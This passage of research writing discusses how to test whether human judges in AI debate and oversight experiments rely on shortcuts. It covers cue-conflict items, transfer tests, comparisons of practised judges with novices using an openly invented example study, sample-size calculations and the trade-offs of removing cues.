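A cue-conflict item is a test case built so that a suspected shortcut points to the wrong answer. To test whether judges favor the side with more quotes, a researcher could make two versions of a finished debate, adding genuine but irrelevant quotes to the correct side in one and to the wrong side in the other. The arguments and the important evidence stay the same. Half of the judges see one version and half see the other.

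In the simple model from earlier, the gap between the two versions estimates how often the judge relies on the cue. Suppose a judge evaluates half of the questions, gets 90% of those right, and settles the other half by counting quotes. This judge scores 95% when the correct side has more quotes and 45% when the wrong side does. The 50-point gap equals the share of questions settled by the cue. A judge who guesses on the other half instead of counting quotes scores 70% on both versions. Only about 250 judgments per version would be enough to detect a fall from 85% to 75%.

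Padding can lower accuracy for other reasons, such as by burying the decisive quote. It helps to pad each side equally often, but the gap could still be misleading if irrelevant quotes hide good evidence more effectively than bad evidence. Judges may also become suspicious if too many items look odd. Researchers should therefore mix conflict items with ordinary ones and withhold answers during the test, or judges may learn to distrust the side with more quotes.

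A small gap may only mean that judges didn't notice the change. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, describe this problem in AI models that judge claims about images. The usual test edits an image so that a false claim becomes true, leaves the text alone, and checks whether the verdict changes. A model can fail because it ignores images or because it didn't perceive the edit. On a small set of science questions, one model scored zero on this test, yet always rated a correct description of the unedited image above one containing a visual error. Khanbayov and Kurban recommend running both tests together. A debate experiment could include a similar check by asking judges, after the verdict, which side had quoted more.

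*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark for AI models, measures separately whether a model notices a cue and whether it uses that cue. A model may correctly identify the source with the better record but barely change its decision when the two sources' records are swapped. A human judge could likewise notice that one side quoted more but give this no weight.

A conflict test measures how much judges rely on a cue, but not where that reliance came from. In the detective-story experiment described earlier, rewritten speeches swayed people who had almost no practice. To isolate the effect of practice, researchers would have to compare how much practised judges and newcomers rely on the cue.

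### Changing one thing at a time

Conflict items can test only for cues that researchers already suspect. A transfer test can also reveal the effect of unsuspected cues, because it moves practised judges to new material where cues specific to the original dataset or protocol should no longer work. Changing the questions, writers, speakers and format one at a time shows which of them the judges' accuracy depended on.

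| What changes | What should stop helping | Other reasons for lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with the same writers | Facts remembered from earlier questions | Harder questions |
| Writers, with the same kind of story | Knowledge of which wrong answers the writers favour | Less clearly worded questions |
| Speakers | Familiarity with how particular speakers lie | Weaker evidence from the new speakers |
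| Format | Habits tied to highlighting, quote marks or word limits | An unfamiliar screen |

If judges have learned to exploit a habit that QuALITY's writers share, testing them on questions by other QuALITY writers would not reveal it. A stricter test would commission questions about similar stories from new writers with different instructions. The new questions should also go through the same filters, because filtering can itself create cues.

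One successful transfer does not establish general skill. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments about news texts to an AI model's training data. The model became better at telling human from AI writing in newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it tended to label human writing as AI and AI writing as human. A researcher who tested only the textbook summaries would have concluded that the skill was general. People may generalise differently from the model, but a human judge could also learn a cue that works on two kinds of material and reverses on a third.

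*More than a Judge* (2026), a study of people who test software, comes closer to the human case. The testers received feedback from an AI system on their reports and later tested a different application. The study compares their first reports on the two applications and describes the transfer as partial. Clearer steps and better structure seemed to carry over more easily than planning what to test, which may depend on how the application works. The comparison does not separate improvement in the testers from differences between the applications. A group of newcomers starting on the new application would have helped separate the two.

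### Practised judges and newcomers

Oversight researchers can solve the same problem by giving both practised judges and novices familiar and new material. The figures below come from an invented study. The practised judges have spent weeks, with feedback, on one set of writers and speakers, while the novices have learned only the rules and the interface. "Familiar" material is unseen questions from the same writers with the same speakers.

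| Invented study | Familiar material | New material | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised judges | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
| Novices | 80% | 77% | 3 points |
| Advantage of practised judges | 8 points | 1 point | 7 points |

Practised judges score ten points lower on the new questions than on the familiar ones, and novices score three points lower. The novices had no chance to learn the familiar material's cues, so their drop suggests that the new questions are a little harder. The other seven points are the part of the practised judges' advantage that depends on the material. Without the novices for comparison, a researcher might attribute the whole ten-point drop to shortcuts.

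This subtraction assumes that greater difficulty lowers both groups' scores equally. If the new questions were so hard that nobody could answer them from the arguments, both groups would score about 50% and even a real skill would give no advantage. Here the novices score 77%, so a real skill could still raise scores. If the novices had scored 55%, the study would provide little evidence about what the practised judges had learned.

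The seven points may also include real knowledge. Judges who have heard arguments about dozens of science fiction stories may understand such plots better, which would help them evaluate evidence in other science fiction but not in medical research. Keeping the kind of story and changing only the writers would preserve this knowledge while removing the writers' habits. Conflict items within the familiar material could also test this. If the practised judges lost their advantage whenever a particular cue was wrong, that cue would explain the advantage better than knowledge of plots.

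A seven-point difference between differences is hard to detect because chance affects all four accuracy figures. To have an 80% probability of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each of the four cells needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Σ*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

judgments, where *p* is the accuracy in each cell and *d* is the difference to detect. The sum is

0.88 × 0.12 + 0.78 × 0.22 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.614,

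so *n* = 7.84 × 0.614 / 0.07², or about 980. The study therefore needs roughly 1,000 judgments per cell and 4,000 in total. That is about ten times as many as Michael and colleagues collected, though fewer than Khan and colleagues did.

Even with 4,000 judgments, the 95% confidence interval around the seven-point estimate would run from about 2 to 12 points. The interval around the one-point advantage on new material would run from about −3 to 5 points. The study could therefore show that some of the advantage depended on the material, but not whether practice had also produced a modest general skill.

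The formula assumes that judgments are independent, but judges differ in skill and questions differ in difficulty. If each judge makes *m* judgments in a cell, and any two judgments by the same judge have a correlation of *ρ*, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. The variation between judges that Michael and colleagues estimated for human debate implies a *ρ* of roughly 0.024. If 20 different judges made 50 judgments each in every cell, the required number would rise to about 2,100 per cell.

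If each judge works on both kinds of material, differences in overall skill don't affect the comparison, though some judges' accuracy will still drop more than others'. Giving both groups the same questions similarly removes differences in difficulty that affect both groups equally. Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that the story or question strongly affected whether judges were right, but they had only about one and a half debates per question.

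Using many novices for a few judgments each also helps keep them inexperienced, since they learn as they go and may no longer be novices after 100 debates. Researchers should also assign practice at random, because unselected newcomers would probably do worse than selected judges, such as Khan and colleagues', on any material. A third group could practise for just as long without being told the answers, which would serve a purpose similar to bogus training in lie detection research.

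### What oversight studies have tested

Published oversight studies have run parts of these tests, but none appears to have run a full transfer test on human judges, in which practised judges and newcomers each answer both familiar and new questions.

| Test | Closest work with people | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-only model | The New York debates, whose data are public | A published model of verdicts using surface cues |
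| Cue-conflict items | The rewritten detective-story debates, and studies in which an AI gave wrong advice | Long practice with feedback before the test |
| Transfer | Khan and colleagues' move from easy articles to hard fiction, and later to weaker speakers | A matched test on familiar material |
| Fresh judges | Carro and colleagues' single-debate experiment | Practised judges on the same questions |

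The studies with wrong AI advice come closest to a complete conflict test, because the rule "trust the AI" leads to the wrong answer whenever the advice is wrong. But participants got that rule mainly from the instructions, not from feedback.

Khan and colleagues changed both difficulty and subject when they moved from articles to fiction, but they were not trying to measure transfer. Michael and colleagues leave the question of whether human judgments remain reliable in new domains to future work. Their project took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results, and a full transfer test would be a much larger project. Testing each of the four changes separately would take ten cells, or about 10,000 judgments.

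### The costs of preventing shortcuts

Researchers can also try to prevent judges from learning shortcuts, but every method has a drawback. For example, withholding the correct answers can also prevent useful learning.

Other kinds of feedback might preserve more of the learning. Karelaia and Hogarth distinguish between telling people the outcome, telling them how they weighted the cues, and telling them how the cues relate to the outcome. The last kind, which they call task information, was the most effective in the learning studies they reviewed. With task information, a debate judge could learn which quote settled the question, or that the side with more quotes is right only half the time. But if the side with more quotes were right 70% of the time, accurate task information would teach the shortcut faster than outcomes alone.

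Balancing the practice questions avoids this problem for known cues. If the correct side quotes more in 140 of 200 debates, a researcher can keep 60 of those and all 60 debates in which it quotes less. Choosing the side that quotes more is then right only half the time, and judges can still receive feedback. However, this discards 80 debates, the remaining ones may be unusually difficult, and judges can still exploit any cue that nobody thought to balance.

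Rotating datasets gives judges less time to learn any one set of cues, but makes progress harder to measure. If the chance of answering correctly varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average difficulty of a random batch of 16 questions has a standard deviation of almost four points, however many people judge each question. A judge's accuracy could therefore rise or fall between batches without any learning. New questions are also scarce, and Michael and colleagues expect that in other domains it will be difficult to keep finding questions on topics the judges don't already know.

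Removing a cue can also remove evidence, as happened when Khan and colleagues took the quotes away from AI judges. Rewriting every speech in the same neutral style would hide a speaker's habits, but it could also introduce a mistake or delete a hesitation that reflected weak evidence. Laubrock faced a similar choice because the human and AI chat messages differed in length. Laubrock removed that cue by cutting every message to its first 25 words, but this meant discarding all shorter messages and the rest of the longer ones.
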